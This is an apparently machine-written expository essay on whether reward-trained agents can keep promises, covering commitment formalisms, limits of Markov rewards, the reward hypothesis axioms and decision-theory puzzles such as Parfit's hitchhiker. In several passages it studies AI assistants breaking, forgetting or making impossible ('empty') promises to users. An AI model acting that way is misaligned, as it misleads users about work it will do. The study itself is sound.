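# Promise-keeping and commitment in agents trained on rewards that ignore the past

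## What a promise is and how agents are trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts step by step, by giving it a numerical score, called a reward, for what it does. In the standard form, the reward for a step depends on the situation at that step and the action the agent takes in it. Promises are hard to fit into this form because they give reasons to act that come from the past. Someone who promised on Monday to return a book on Friday has a reason to return it on Friday because of what happened on Monday. Assistants built on language models now make promises in conversations dozens of turns long, and developers train these assistants partly by reward.

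Suppose a user is preparing a grant application with such an assistant. In turn 2, the user asks it to check every figure in the text against the budget once the budget is final, before the application is submitted, and the assistant agrees. They then work on other parts of the application. In turn 20, the user pastes in the final budget and asks for a shorter title, without mentioning the check. The assistant can supply only the title, which may well please the user, or it can also check the figures, as it agreed to.

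### The parts of a commitment

The promise is what the assistant said in turn 2, and the commitment is what it took on by saying it. Long before chatbots, computer scientists developed a vocabulary for commitments while studying multi-agent systems, in which separately built programs deal with one another. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation C(x, y, G, p), in which the debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p, and the context group G supplies the norms and settles disputes. Singh left out time for simplicity. Fornara and Colombetti (2004), in *A commitment-based approach to agent communication*, added it by using "temporal propositions" to represent what a debtor has committed to. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, draw on both accounts for a six-part definition, $c = \langle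 x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$, in which the debtor owes the creditor an action once a condition holds, within a time window, unless released.

| Part | Symbol | In the grant application |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | $x$ | the assistant |
| Creditor | $y$ | the user |
| Condition | $\varphi$ | the budget is final |
| Action | $\alpha$ | checking every figure against the budget |
| Release | $\rho$ | the user calls the check off |
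| Time window | $\delta$ | before the application goes in |

The assistant created this commitment by agreeing to the user's request. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) starts from the rule that one agent normally cannot commit another. A request only sets up a "precommitment", which the hearer turns into a commitment by accepting. This need for agreement distinguishes a promise from an instruction. It also fits the ordinary moral view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), promissory obligations are voluntary, and people owe them only to those they have promised. Philosophers disagree about why promises bind (the main candidates are a power to bind oneself, a social convention and the expectations a promise raises), but the six parts do not depend on the answer.

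A conditional commitment can exist before it requires any action. In the 2002 scheme, it stays conditional until its condition comes true, then becomes active, and ends as fulfilled or violated. So the assistant does nothing wrong by leaving the figures alone in turn 11. If the funder withdraws the grant and nobody ever finalises the budget, the commitment lapses and nobody has failed. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* gives this outcome its own state, "expired".

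Some promises require a statement to become true at some moment within a time window, as with checking the figures by Friday. Others require it to stay true throughout the window, as with keeping a draft private for a week. A leak on Tuesday breaks the promise of privacy at once, whereas the promise to check the figures usually stays open until Friday. However, the rules in *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2003) allow a system to mark a statement false early if it can no longer come true in time. A seller who promises a buyer a particular painting by Friday, but permanently sells it to somebody else on Wednesday, is in breach on Wednesday.

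Two acts can end a commitment early. In Singh's scheme, the debtor may cancel the commitment as far as the group's policies allow, or the creditor or the context group may release the debtor. Release counts as neither success nor failure but "lets the debtor off the hook". Fornara and Colombetti use "cancel" only for an act by the creditor of an existing commitment, so their cancelling is close to Singh's releasing. On either usage, an assistant that announces in turn 19 that it has dropped the check has not released itself. Roth's *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* treats the promisee's special position in this respect as a distinctive feature of promising, and adds that it brings a responsibility to grant release when appropriate.

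When several people share an assistant, it also matters who is speaking. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the power to release a particular commitment "standing". The creditor has standing, as does anyone the creditor has named to decide the matter or anyone the operator's policy (the rules of whoever runs the assistant) allows to release the commitment. Seniority alone does not confer it. If the user's manager writes that the assistant need not check the figures, the commitment remains in force unless a policy gives managers this power. If a colleague reports that the user no longer wants the check, the report is evidence of a release, and the assistant should ask the user. A colleague without standing also cannot revive a commitment the user has ended.

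### Predictions, intentions and offers

Many sentences about the future create no commitment to act. *A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) gives the example of a friend who has hired a coach to an anti-war demonstration and wants to know whether to keep the speaker a seat. The speaker has not decided, but it is already Friday and a change of mind is unlikely, so the speaker predicts that they will come. Later, the speaker decides to come and tells the friend of this intention. In both cases the speaker owes the friend honesty, reasonable grounds, and a warning if things change. If Saturday's newspapers persuade the speaker that the war is right after all, the speaker can call in time for the friend to fill the seat, and owes nothing more. If the speaker had promised to come, they would still be obliged to go even after giving a warning.

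A promise differs from even a very firm forecast, as an example from Owens shows. A guest will enjoy a party only if the speaker stays away, and the speaker tells the guest, with regret, that a doctor expects a vaccine to keep them in bed for 48 hours. This may give the guest more assurance than any declaration of intention. Yet if the doctor turns out to be wrong, the speaker may go to the party, perhaps after warning the guest. People can also announce a firm decision, invite others to plan around it, and add that they are not promising. For the assistant in turn 20, politely giving notice that it will skip the check would be enough only if it had described a plan rather than made a promise.

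The formal schemes have trouble distinguishing promises from predictions. Fornara and Colombetti acknowledge that the 2002 specification treats telling someone that one will do something and promising to do it as the same operation. Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* separates "practical" commitments, about what the debtor will bring about, from "dialectical" ones, about what the debtor claims to be true. A prediction creates only a dialectical commitment, while a promise creates a practical one.

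An offer is closer to a promise. Singh counts it as a conditional commitment. For example, a professor who mails a student an offer of an assistantship is committed from the moment of mailing, though the student may still decline. Whoever makes an offer does not have to act on it until the other side accepts. Tang and colleagues therefore report a chatbot's offer to draft something separately from its promises of later action. They do not count statements of ability ("I can set reminders") as commitments, nor remarks such as "let me check that" when the agent checks within the same turn.

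Owens holds that nobody promises without intending to take on an obligation. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah held instead that a promise is valid whenever the speaker's behaviour can reasonably be taken as a sign of that intention. Owens replies with the example of a groom who takes part in a real wedding ceremony, believing it is a rehearsal in which a former partner is standing in for his fiancée. He has behaved exactly like someone binding himself, but it seems wrong to say that he now has to give up his fiancée.

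If Owens is right, whether a language model ever promises depends on whether it has intentions of the required kind, which is hard to settle. The computer scientists' definitions avoid that question. In Singh's example, an airline that sells 120 tickets for 100 seats has a commitment to every ticket holder, although it cannot have the goal of seating them all. Fornara and Colombetti give a practical reason for leaving mental states out: when agents come from different makers, nobody can assume much about how the others reason internally. That reason applies fully to language models and favours judging their conduct by the public test. Under that test, however, an agent can acquire commitments through careless phrasing.

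### When the promised act does not happen

Say the assistant returns a shorter title in turn 20 and no check. That silence is compatible with several quite different histories.

The assistant has broken its promise if the commitment was active, the check was possible, and it took the promise into account but did something else. It has forgotten the promise if the exchange in turn 2 had no influence on its reply. Forgetting can happen because the early turns have dropped out of the text the model can read, or because the model can still read them but doesn't use them. The user sees the same reply in either case, so telling a broken promise from a forgotten one takes further evidence, such as whether the model can restate the promise when asked, or whether it keeps the promise when doing so has no downside.

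If the user released the assistant from its promise in turn 15, not acting on it is not a failure. Acting anyway would be a mistake, which is fairly harmless if the assistant promised to check figures but less so if it promised to place an order or send an invitation to a client.

The "empty commitments" in Tang and colleagues' title are promises that are impossible to keep from the start. A promise passes their test if the agent, with its actual tools and running conditions, could carry out the promised act within the window when the condition holds. An agent with no email tool fails if it promises to email a summary. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes fails if it promises a reminder tomorrow, because it will not be running when the reminder is due. An agent that cannot pass work to a human fails if it promises that a colleague will call back. The promise about the budget passes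 because its condition arrives in a message from the user, and the assistant runs whenever the user writes.

Anyone who knows the agent's set-up can identify an empty commitment in the turn in which the agent makes it, whereas a breach shows only in what the agent does later. A promise can also become impossible to keep after the agent makes it, as when an assistant agrees to book a room and the room then closes for the day. The original promise may have been sound, and the assistant should verify the closure before dropping the promise.

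### Learning from reward

At each step $t$ of reinforcement learning the agent is in a state $s_t$, a description of its situation, and takes an action $a_t$. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. A new state follows, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. Training aims at the highest return, which adds up rewards from the present step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

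The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If each turn is one step, turn 20 is 18 steps after turn 2, so at turn 2 a reward in turn 20 counts for about 15% of its full value when $\gamma$ is 0.9, about 83% when it is 0.99, and 100% when it is 1. The sum includes only rewards from the current turn onward, so by turn 20 it no longer includes whatever the assistant gained in turns 3 to 19 because the user trusted it.

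Most of the theory also assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, and the earlier history adds no information. Designers must therefore include in the state any part of the history that affects those probabilities. A photograph of a chessboard lacks the property because castling is legal only if the king has not yet moved, which the photograph does not show. Adding that fact to the state removes this gap. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state.

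However, the Markov property concerns prediction, and a promise can matter without helping to predict anything. If the user has forgotten about the check, events may unfold the same way whether or not the assistant agreed to it. A state description that omits the promise can then satisfy the Markov property. A reward computed from such a description is history-blind, meaning it is the same whatever the agent promised earlier.

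In a conversation with a language model, the state is typically the whole text so far and the action is the next reply, as in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Hista and Numca* (2026), each action instead adds one token (a word or piece of a word), and a reward comes only when the text ends. Both set $\gamma$ to 1, while *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps it below 1 and allows the reward to be any function of the history, the reply and what comes back. In all three, a promise made in turn 2 is still part of the state in turn 20, word for word, provided nobody has cut the transcript. A reward for conversations can therefore be Markov in form without being history-blind. Whether it is history-blind depends on whether the scoring procedure uses the promise.

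The reason for keeping a promise lies in the past, while a standard reward depends on the present. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross, on whom Singh draws, listed promises among the previous acts that give rise to duties. Imagine two conversations that reach the same draft, the same final budget and the same request for a shorter title, but the assistant agreed to check the figures in only one of them. The assistant owes the user that check only in the conversation where it agreed. A reward based on the draft, the budget and the request is the same in both conversations. The return is also the same, unless skipping the check has some later effect, such as the user noticing the unchecked figures and giving the conversation a poor rating.

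## What a reward that ignores the past can and cannot ask for

In a simple example, a neighbour has handed an agent a drill, either as a gift or as a loan that the agent promised to return. The agent is now at home with the drill, and the physical state is the same in both cases. Returning the drill carries a penalty of 2, keeping it carries none, and the episode ends after either action. A designer wants the agent to return the drill if and only if the neighbour lent it, and may use any Markov reward on the physical state.

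### The drill, step by step

The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return an agent can get by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then choosing as well as possible. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, builds it from the reward for the present step and the best value available in the next state:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

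Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. Neither depends on how the agent reached $s$. In a finite environment with $\gamma$ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, which assigns one number to each state-action pair. An agent that remembers the handover cannot do better, because the same future rewards are available with the same probabilities whether the handover was a loan or a gift.

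The designer's rule is strictly best only if returning has the higher value after a loan and keeping has the higher value after a gift. But with a Markov reward on the physical state, neither $Q^*(s,\text{return})$ nor $Q^*(s,\text{keep})$ depends on whether there was a loan or a gift, so no such reward can meet both requirements.

If the designer adds a bonus $b$ for returning the drill, returning it is worth $b-2$ and keeping it is worth 0. The agent keeps borrowed drills if $b$ is below 2, but if $b$ is above 2, it also returns drills it was given as presents. Rewarding the agent for making the promise doesn't help either, because it has already received that reward when it decides whether to return the drill.

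With a bonus of exactly 2, every policy is optimal, including returning only borrowed drills, returning only presents, or tossing a coin. Because the reward doesn't favour promise-keeping, what a trained agent does will depend on other things, such as the habits it had before training. A small change also breaks the tie. If the walk to the neighbour's house subtracts 2.01 from the reward, keeping every drill becomes strictly best.

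Averaging over many drills does not change this. Let $p$ be the share of drills that are loans, and let the agent return a borrowed drill with probability $x$ and a present with probability $y$. Its expected return per drill is

$$(b-2)\,\bigl(px + (1-p)y\bigr).$$

The second bracket is the share of drills that the agent returns, regardless of which ones they are. If half of the drills are loans and half are presents, an agent that returns exactly the borrowed ones earns as much as one that returns exactly the presents, whatever the bonus is.

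This assumes the same future follows in both cases. If the neighbour remembers the loan and later refuses to lend a ladder, the physical state no longer predicts what happens next, and the derivation does not apply.

Any policy that always picks the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. One such reward gives 1 for the action that the policy prescribes and 0 for every other action. So the designer can make it strictly best to return every drill or, if the state includes the day, to return drills only on Fridays.

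### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the general problem of a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Alice can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal while every other policy does worse. Alternatively, she can rank policies, leaving some pairs unranked. She can also rank trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions, and so prefer reaching a goal safely within thirty steps to reaching it by a dangerous route. A reward realises the task if the values it produces from the starting state meet Alice's requirements.

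Their Theorem 4.1 states that each of these three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward realises. The policies they consider choose an action from the current state alone, so if the state is purely physical, none of them can express the rule "return the drill if and only if the neighbour lent it". A ranking of trajectories can express it, because a trajectory includes the handover.

In one of their examples, the state is the agent's position on a grid, and the task is to choose any of the four directions and always move that way. A shorter account that Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) wrote for DeepMind's website uses a robot that must go all the way round a block, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Both routes pass through every cell of the loop. If both routes are optimal, both directions must be optimal in every cell, so stepping back and forth between two cells forever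 is optimal too. The right move depends on which way the robot was already going, which cannot be determined from its position.

Their smallest example resembles the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"). It has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. One uses action 1 in the left state and the other uses action 2 there, so if both policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in the left state. The same is true of the right state. The two policies that use the same action in both states are then optimal as well, although Alice wanted to exclude them. Abel and colleagues add that no change to the discount factor or the transition probabilities prevents this.

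The drill example has the XOR structure if the agent chooses whether to borrow the drill or accept it as a gift. Let $r_B$, $r_G$, $r_R$ and $r_K$ be the rewards for borrowing the drill, accepting it as a gift, returning it and keeping it, with costs included.

| What the agent does | Wanted? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows, then returns | Yes | $r_B + \gamma r_R$ |
| Accepts a gift, then keeps | Yes | $r_G + \gamma r_K$ |
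| Borrows, then keeps | No | $r_B + \gamma r_K$ |
| Accepts a gift, then returns | No | $r_G + \gamma r_R$ |

The returns of the two wanted sequences add up to the same total as those of the two unwanted ones, so the wanted sequences cannot both have higher returns than both unwanted ones. Raising $r_B$, the reward for promising, raises the return from keeping the promise and from breaking it by the same amount.

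Abel and colleagues also describe a different kind of failure, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The policies must have the same value, so no reward can make one better than the other. This matters for conditional promises. Suppose two assistants agree to check a budget once it is final, but only one would do it. If nobody ever finalises the budget, both assistants get the same return. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the designer cares about what an agent would do or only about what it does.

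For any finite environment and any task of these three kinds, Abel and colleagues give a procedure that determines whether a suitable Markov reward exists and produces one if it does. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the expected discounted number of times the agent takes the corresponding action in the corresponding state. The requirement that one policy have a higher value than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The procedure uses linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, to search for rewards that satisfy all of them by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

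The acceptable policies need to be compared only with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state, which avoids a potentially huge number of comparisons. Any other unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time, and one of these neighbours must appear along the way. The running time is therefore polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

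Abel and colleagues tested how common unrealisable tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and running the procedure on each set. The environments were tiny, usually with four states and three actions. The researchers varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More tasks had one under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as they all have higher value than the rest.

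So unrealisable tasks also occur outside specially constructed examples. But the experiment used random tasks, so it gives little evidence of how often unrealisable ones occur among tasks that people care about. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be specific to their environments.

### Priorities, risk and possibilities

Even a designer whose reward distinguishes loans from presents has to decide how much weight to give a kept promise relative to other aims. Skalse and Abate examined which of these trade-offs a single Markov reward can express. They define a task as a ranking of all policies. Agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must rank imperfect ones correctly. This definition is demanding. If a task only required making a particular policy optimal, their observation about policies that depend on the state would remove most of the difficulty.

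They show that in multi-objective tasks, where an agent has several separate rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on those rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out lexicographic priority, which ranks policies by one reward and uses a second only to break ties. A designer who wants promise-keeping to come before helpfulness, however small the breach and however great the help, is asking for lexicographic priority. In a finite environment, a large enough weight on promises would still make the designer's preferred policy optimal, but the reward would rank some other policies wrongly.

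The past can matter in these tasks even without a promise. Suppose the aim is to make the smaller of two totals as large as possible, and the agent can add one unit to either. The best choice depends on how much of each it has already collected, which the state may not show.

Risk-sensitive tasks pose a similar problem. A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of reward adds less utility. Skalse and Abate prove that switching to another Markov reward cannot reproduce this function. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by scaling and shifting. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including physically impossible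 ones, and they acknowledge exceptions in particular environments.

Modal tasks concern what an agent is able to do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. Promises create many demands of this kind. For example, a borrower should not pass the drill on to somebody about to leave the country. For any one environment, some Markov reward ranks policies as the modal task does, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the modal part makes no real difference. The designer would have to work out separately for each environment which actions make it impossible to return the drill. The designer lacks this knowledge of the environment, and a better record of the past would not supply it.

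### The axiom that makes the past irrelevant

The *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton formulated in 2004, is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to hold. They start with preferences over whole histories and over gambles between histories. By a classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, such preferences amount to maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

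- **Completeness:** any two gambles are comparable, even if only as equally good.
- **Transitivity:** whoever ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

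A preference for returning borrowed drills and keeping presents can satisfy all four. One such preference gives the two wanted sequences a utility of 1 and the two unwanted ones a utility of 0, and ranks gambles by their expected utility. By this standard, an agent can coherently care how it got the drill.

The four axioms even guarantee a reward of a sort, namely the change in utility that each new step brings. But this reward depends on everything that came before, so computing it can require a complete memory. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. They state it as indifference between two gambles. In terms of utility it says that for any first step $t$ and any continuations $A$ and $B$,

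$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr),$$

where $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary with the step. A first step can therefore narrow the gap between two continuations, or close it, but never reverse it.

Let $A$ be returning the drill and $B$ keeping it. If $t$ is borrowing the drill, the designer wants the left side to be positive, so $u(A)$ must be greater than $u(B)$. If $t$ is accepting the drill as a present, the designer wants the left side to be negative, so $u(A)$ must be less than $u(B)$. These inequalities cannot both hold, so the designer's preference violates the fifth axiom.

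This axiom makes the past irrelevant. A simpler form, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) call memorylessness in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, is that $A$ is at least as good as $B$ if and only if $t \cdot A$ is at least as good as $t \cdot B$. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, the two versions are equivalent if $\gamma(t)$ may also exceed 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate memorylessness with an environment in which two routes lead into a state and two lead out. The four classical axioms alone allow the better way out to depend on the way in, but adding memorylessness rules this out.

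They argue that this is reasonable, suggesting that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. The drill is a counterexample because we can predict the future equally well from its physical state whether it was lent or given, but we cannot tell from that state which future is better.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already stated the requirement as an explicit assumption, called Markov preference, alongside seven axioms. Under this assumption, preferences between ways of continuing from a state do not depend on the time or the history. Pitis defends it partly as a constraint on how engineers build agents, which is a weaker claim than that rational agents must ignore the past.

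Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude from this work, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms and should ask whether that is appropriate. For promises, the fifth axiom is appropriate only if the state already contains what the agent promised.

### Enlarging the state

That condition suggests the main reply to all these examples, which is that the designer chose too small a state. If the state also includes whether the drill is on loan, the single physical state becomes two. The designer can then add a bonus of 3 for returning a borrowed drill and none for returning a gift. Returning is worth 1 after a loan and −2 after a gift, while keeping is worth 0 in both cases. This makes the rule the designer wanted strictly best, and the reward is still Markov.

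The same method works for many other tasks. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, the designer uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, to specify rewards that depend on the past, and an algorithm builds the larger state automatically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that automata called reward machines serve the same purpose, keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again. Pitis gives a general construction that groups all histories that end in the same physical state and leave the agent with the same preferences about what to do next. Each group becomes one state of the larger description. At the extreme, the whole history can serve as the state, which makes every reward Markov.

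The impossibility results therefore concern a task together with a particular description of the state. They do not rule out using reinforcement learning to produce an agent that keeps promises. But adding memory to the state does not help with every goal. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another can violate independence and continuity, two of the four classical axioms. A goal that violates these axioms has no expected-utility form, even over complete histories.

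The reply also assumes that the designer knows which past facts matter and can record them correctly. Pitis's construction does not provide this knowledge because it starts from complete preferences about what to do after every history. The construction may also produce infinitely many states from a finite physical environment. One extra fact is enough for the drill, but ten promises that can each be open or closed independently give 1,024 combinations, before counting conditions, deadlines and releases. Abel and colleagues gave this kind of growth as a reason to study Markov rewards.

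Recording the promise in the state is also not enough, because the reward has to depend on the record and the policy has to have access to it. An agent's training can leave out the past in the state, the reward, or the policy's input.

*Blindness in the state description* means that the state contains no record of the relevant past. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) gives the example of an agent that sees a picture of itself on a grid. The picture shows whether the agent is standing on an item now, but not which items it has already visited. A reward or policy that uses only the picture therefore can't take those earlier visits into account. *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that the Markov property can fail in the rewards, the transitions or both. With the drill, it fails only in the reward the designer wants.

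*Blindness in the reward* can persist even when the state is complete. If the state records whether the drill is on loan but the reward for returning it is the same either way, the original derivation still applies, and the agent treats a drill on loan the same as one that isn't.

*Blindness in the policy* means that the reward takes the promise into account but the agent cannot do so when it acts. Keep the bonus of 3 for borrowed drills, and suppose the agent sees only the physical state. If it returns drills with probability $q$, its expected reward per drill is

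$$q\,\bigl(p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-2)\bigr) = q\,(3p-2).$$

An agent that can't tell which drills are loans does best to return every drill if more than two thirds of them are loans, and none if fewer are. With 90% loans, it returns everything and earns a reward of 0.7 per drill, while an agent that could tell which were loans would earn 0.9.

This agent behaves just like one whose reward gives a large bonus for returning any drill, since both return even drills they were given as presents. If both were trained further with access to the loan record, the agent with the blind policy would learn to keep presents, while the agent with the blind reward would go on returning them.

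## Whether it is rational to keep a promise after its benefits have been received

A designer can enlarge the state so that a reward favours returning borrowed drills. That leaves open whether a borrower who has finished with the drill has any good reason to return it, which philosophers and economists have argued about for decades. The case for breaking the promise has four steps:

1. A rational agent compares its options only by the outcomes it can still bring about.
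2. Once the agent has received the benefit of a promise, keeping the promise has a cost and brings nothing more.
3. So a rational agent breaks the promise.
4. Anyone who foresees this will not rely on the agent's word, so the agent never receives the benefit.

### The traveller in the desert

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates the last step with a traveller whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver around is a stranger, who could take the traveller home. The traveller cannot pay now but promises a large reward on arrival. However, the traveller cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or a tone of voice always gives them away. They are also "never self-denying", meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Once they are home, paying would be worse for them, so they know that they would not pay. The stranger can see this,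 and the traveller spends the night in the desert.

Parfit argues that a traveller who knows they are never self-denying cannot decide to keep the promise, even though that decision would get them home, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. To make the decision, the traveller would have to believe that they are sometimes self-denying.

Suppose the lift is worth 1,000 to the traveller and the reward costs 100. A traveller who would pay ends up with 900, and one who would not ends up with 0. The stranger does not have to be a perfect judge of character for honesty to be worthwhile. If honest travellers get a lift with probability $p$ and dishonest ones with probability $q$, honesty does better when

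$$900\,p > 1000\,q.$$

With $p$ at 0.95, this holds whenever $q$ is below 0.855. If the reward were 500, $q$ would have to be below 0.475, so the larger the promised reward, the more perceptive the stranger must be for honesty to be worthwhile.

Decision theorists now mostly discuss a later version, which *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (Academian and Heighn) quotes. In it, the traveller is about to die of thirst, and the driver is an expert at reading facial expressions. The traveller still makes the sacrifice after receiving the benefit.

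Parfit does not think that the example refutes the view that rationality consists in pursuing one's own interest. On that view, the traveller should become trustworthy if they can. If they refuse and come to harm, this does not count against the view, just as a doctor is not to blame when a patient refuses to move to a healthier climate and dies. The view still implies that the payment itself is irrational. Parfit accepts this and concludes that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

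### Whether keeping a promise brings only costs

Step 2 is false of most promises. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. If the farmer whose crops ripen first accepts help and then refuses to return it, the neighbours will shun that farmer and won't help again next year.

If returning the help lowers the farmer's payoff by 10, and losing the neighbours' help lowers it by 2 a year from next year on, the right choice depends on the yearly discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the present value of the future loss is 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18, so the farmer should return the help. With a factor of 0.8 it is only 8, so the farmer should not. In Gauthier's version there is no future loss, because the farmer sells up after the harvest and retires to Florida, indifferent to the neighbour left behind.

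A promise to a dying person can leave even fewer incentives to keep it. Someone promises a dying friend, with nobody else in the room, to give the friend's savings to a small museum. Once the friend dies, nobody will find out what happened to the money, the friend cannot be disappointed, and the two will have no further dealings. Yet many people think the promise still binds.

The promisor might feel guilty about keeping the money, and avoiding that guilt is a reason to pay. But if it were the only reason, taking a pill that removed the guilt would work just as well as paying. Experiments can help establish whether people keep promises out of guilt, but they can't establish whether someone who took the pill would still have a reason to pay the museum.

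### Whether the past can matter to a rational choice

The best-known defence of step 1 is *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, by the economist Peter Hammond (1988). It represents decisions as trees, in which the branches are choices and chance events and each path ends in a consequence. Behaviour must be consistent in subtrees, meaning that an agent partway through a tree chooses as it would if the remaining part were the whole problem. The consequences it selects must also not depend on the tree's structure. Hammond proves that such an agent satisfies the independence axiom and, if its behaviour is also continuous, maximises expected utility.

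In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain how an agent's preferences can lead it to abandon its plans. Suppose an agent prefers option $g$ to option $f$ while it doesn't know whether it will rain, but would prefer $f$ if it learned that it will rain, and also if it learned that it won't. It plans to take $g$, then looks at the forecast and switches to $f$ whatever the forecast is. An agent that considers only what lies ahead can avoid such reversals by having preferences of the kind Hammond describes. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) presents the aim as avoiding outcomes that the agent could have known it would regret.

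The traveller in the desert also suffers an outcome they could have predicted and will regret, but Hammond's theorem does not help them. In the theorem's decision trees, the probabilities of chance events do not depend on the agent's later choices, but the stranger's decision depends on what the traveller would do at home. The theorem also takes the set of consequences as given. If "home, having broken a promise" and "home, having promised nothing" are different consequences, an agent can satisfy all of Hammond's conditions and still pay the stranger.

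The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This preference already violates independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good results is exactly as good as either result. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then points out that his mother has the same options as before and still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. Machina expects her to answer that Benjamin has had his chance.

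A mother who considered only the future would have to agree with Benjamin, and agree again after each new toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson add that tossing again only when Abigail wins would be unfair. Benjamin would win if he won the first toss, or if he lost it and won the second, so his chance would be 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

Machina holds that a risk someone has borne still matters after it is over. The mother's later preferences follow from her original preferences over complete courses of events, given the toss that took place. The drawback is that later choices then agree with plans by construction, so the same reasoning would justify sticking to any plan, even a foolish one.

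Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that sticking to a plan makes sense when it preserves a benefit the plan provided. A toss to decide between children gives each a fair chance, which benefits even the loser, and ignoring the result would take that benefit back. They contrast this with a bet on an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 black and green balls in unknown proportion. A bettor who dislikes unknown odds bets on red, because the chance of winning is exactly one third, and then learns that the ball is not green. The chance of red could now be anywhere from one third to certainty. Staying with the original bet for the sake of its known odds would preserve nothing, because the odds are no longer known.

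On this test, a promise can matter after its benefits have arrived if breaking it would take back something it gave the promisee. It isn't obvious what that would be in the dying friend's case, and the accounts of promising discussed below differ on it.

### Resolute choice

McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, rejects the requirement that an agent partway through a decision tree choose as it would if the tree began there. A *resolute* agent adopts the best plan at the outset and then carries out that plan because it adopted it.

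The desert case shows how resoluteness differs from the alternatives that Bradley and Stefánsson describe. A *myopic* traveller intends to pay, doesn't foresee changing their mind, and keeps the money once home. A *sophisticated* traveller foresees keeping the money, so looks for another way to win the stranger's trust, such as handing over a watch as security. A resolute traveller plans to pay, and does. The traveller would have been glad to use a device that forced them to pay, and resoluteness gets them the same result without one.

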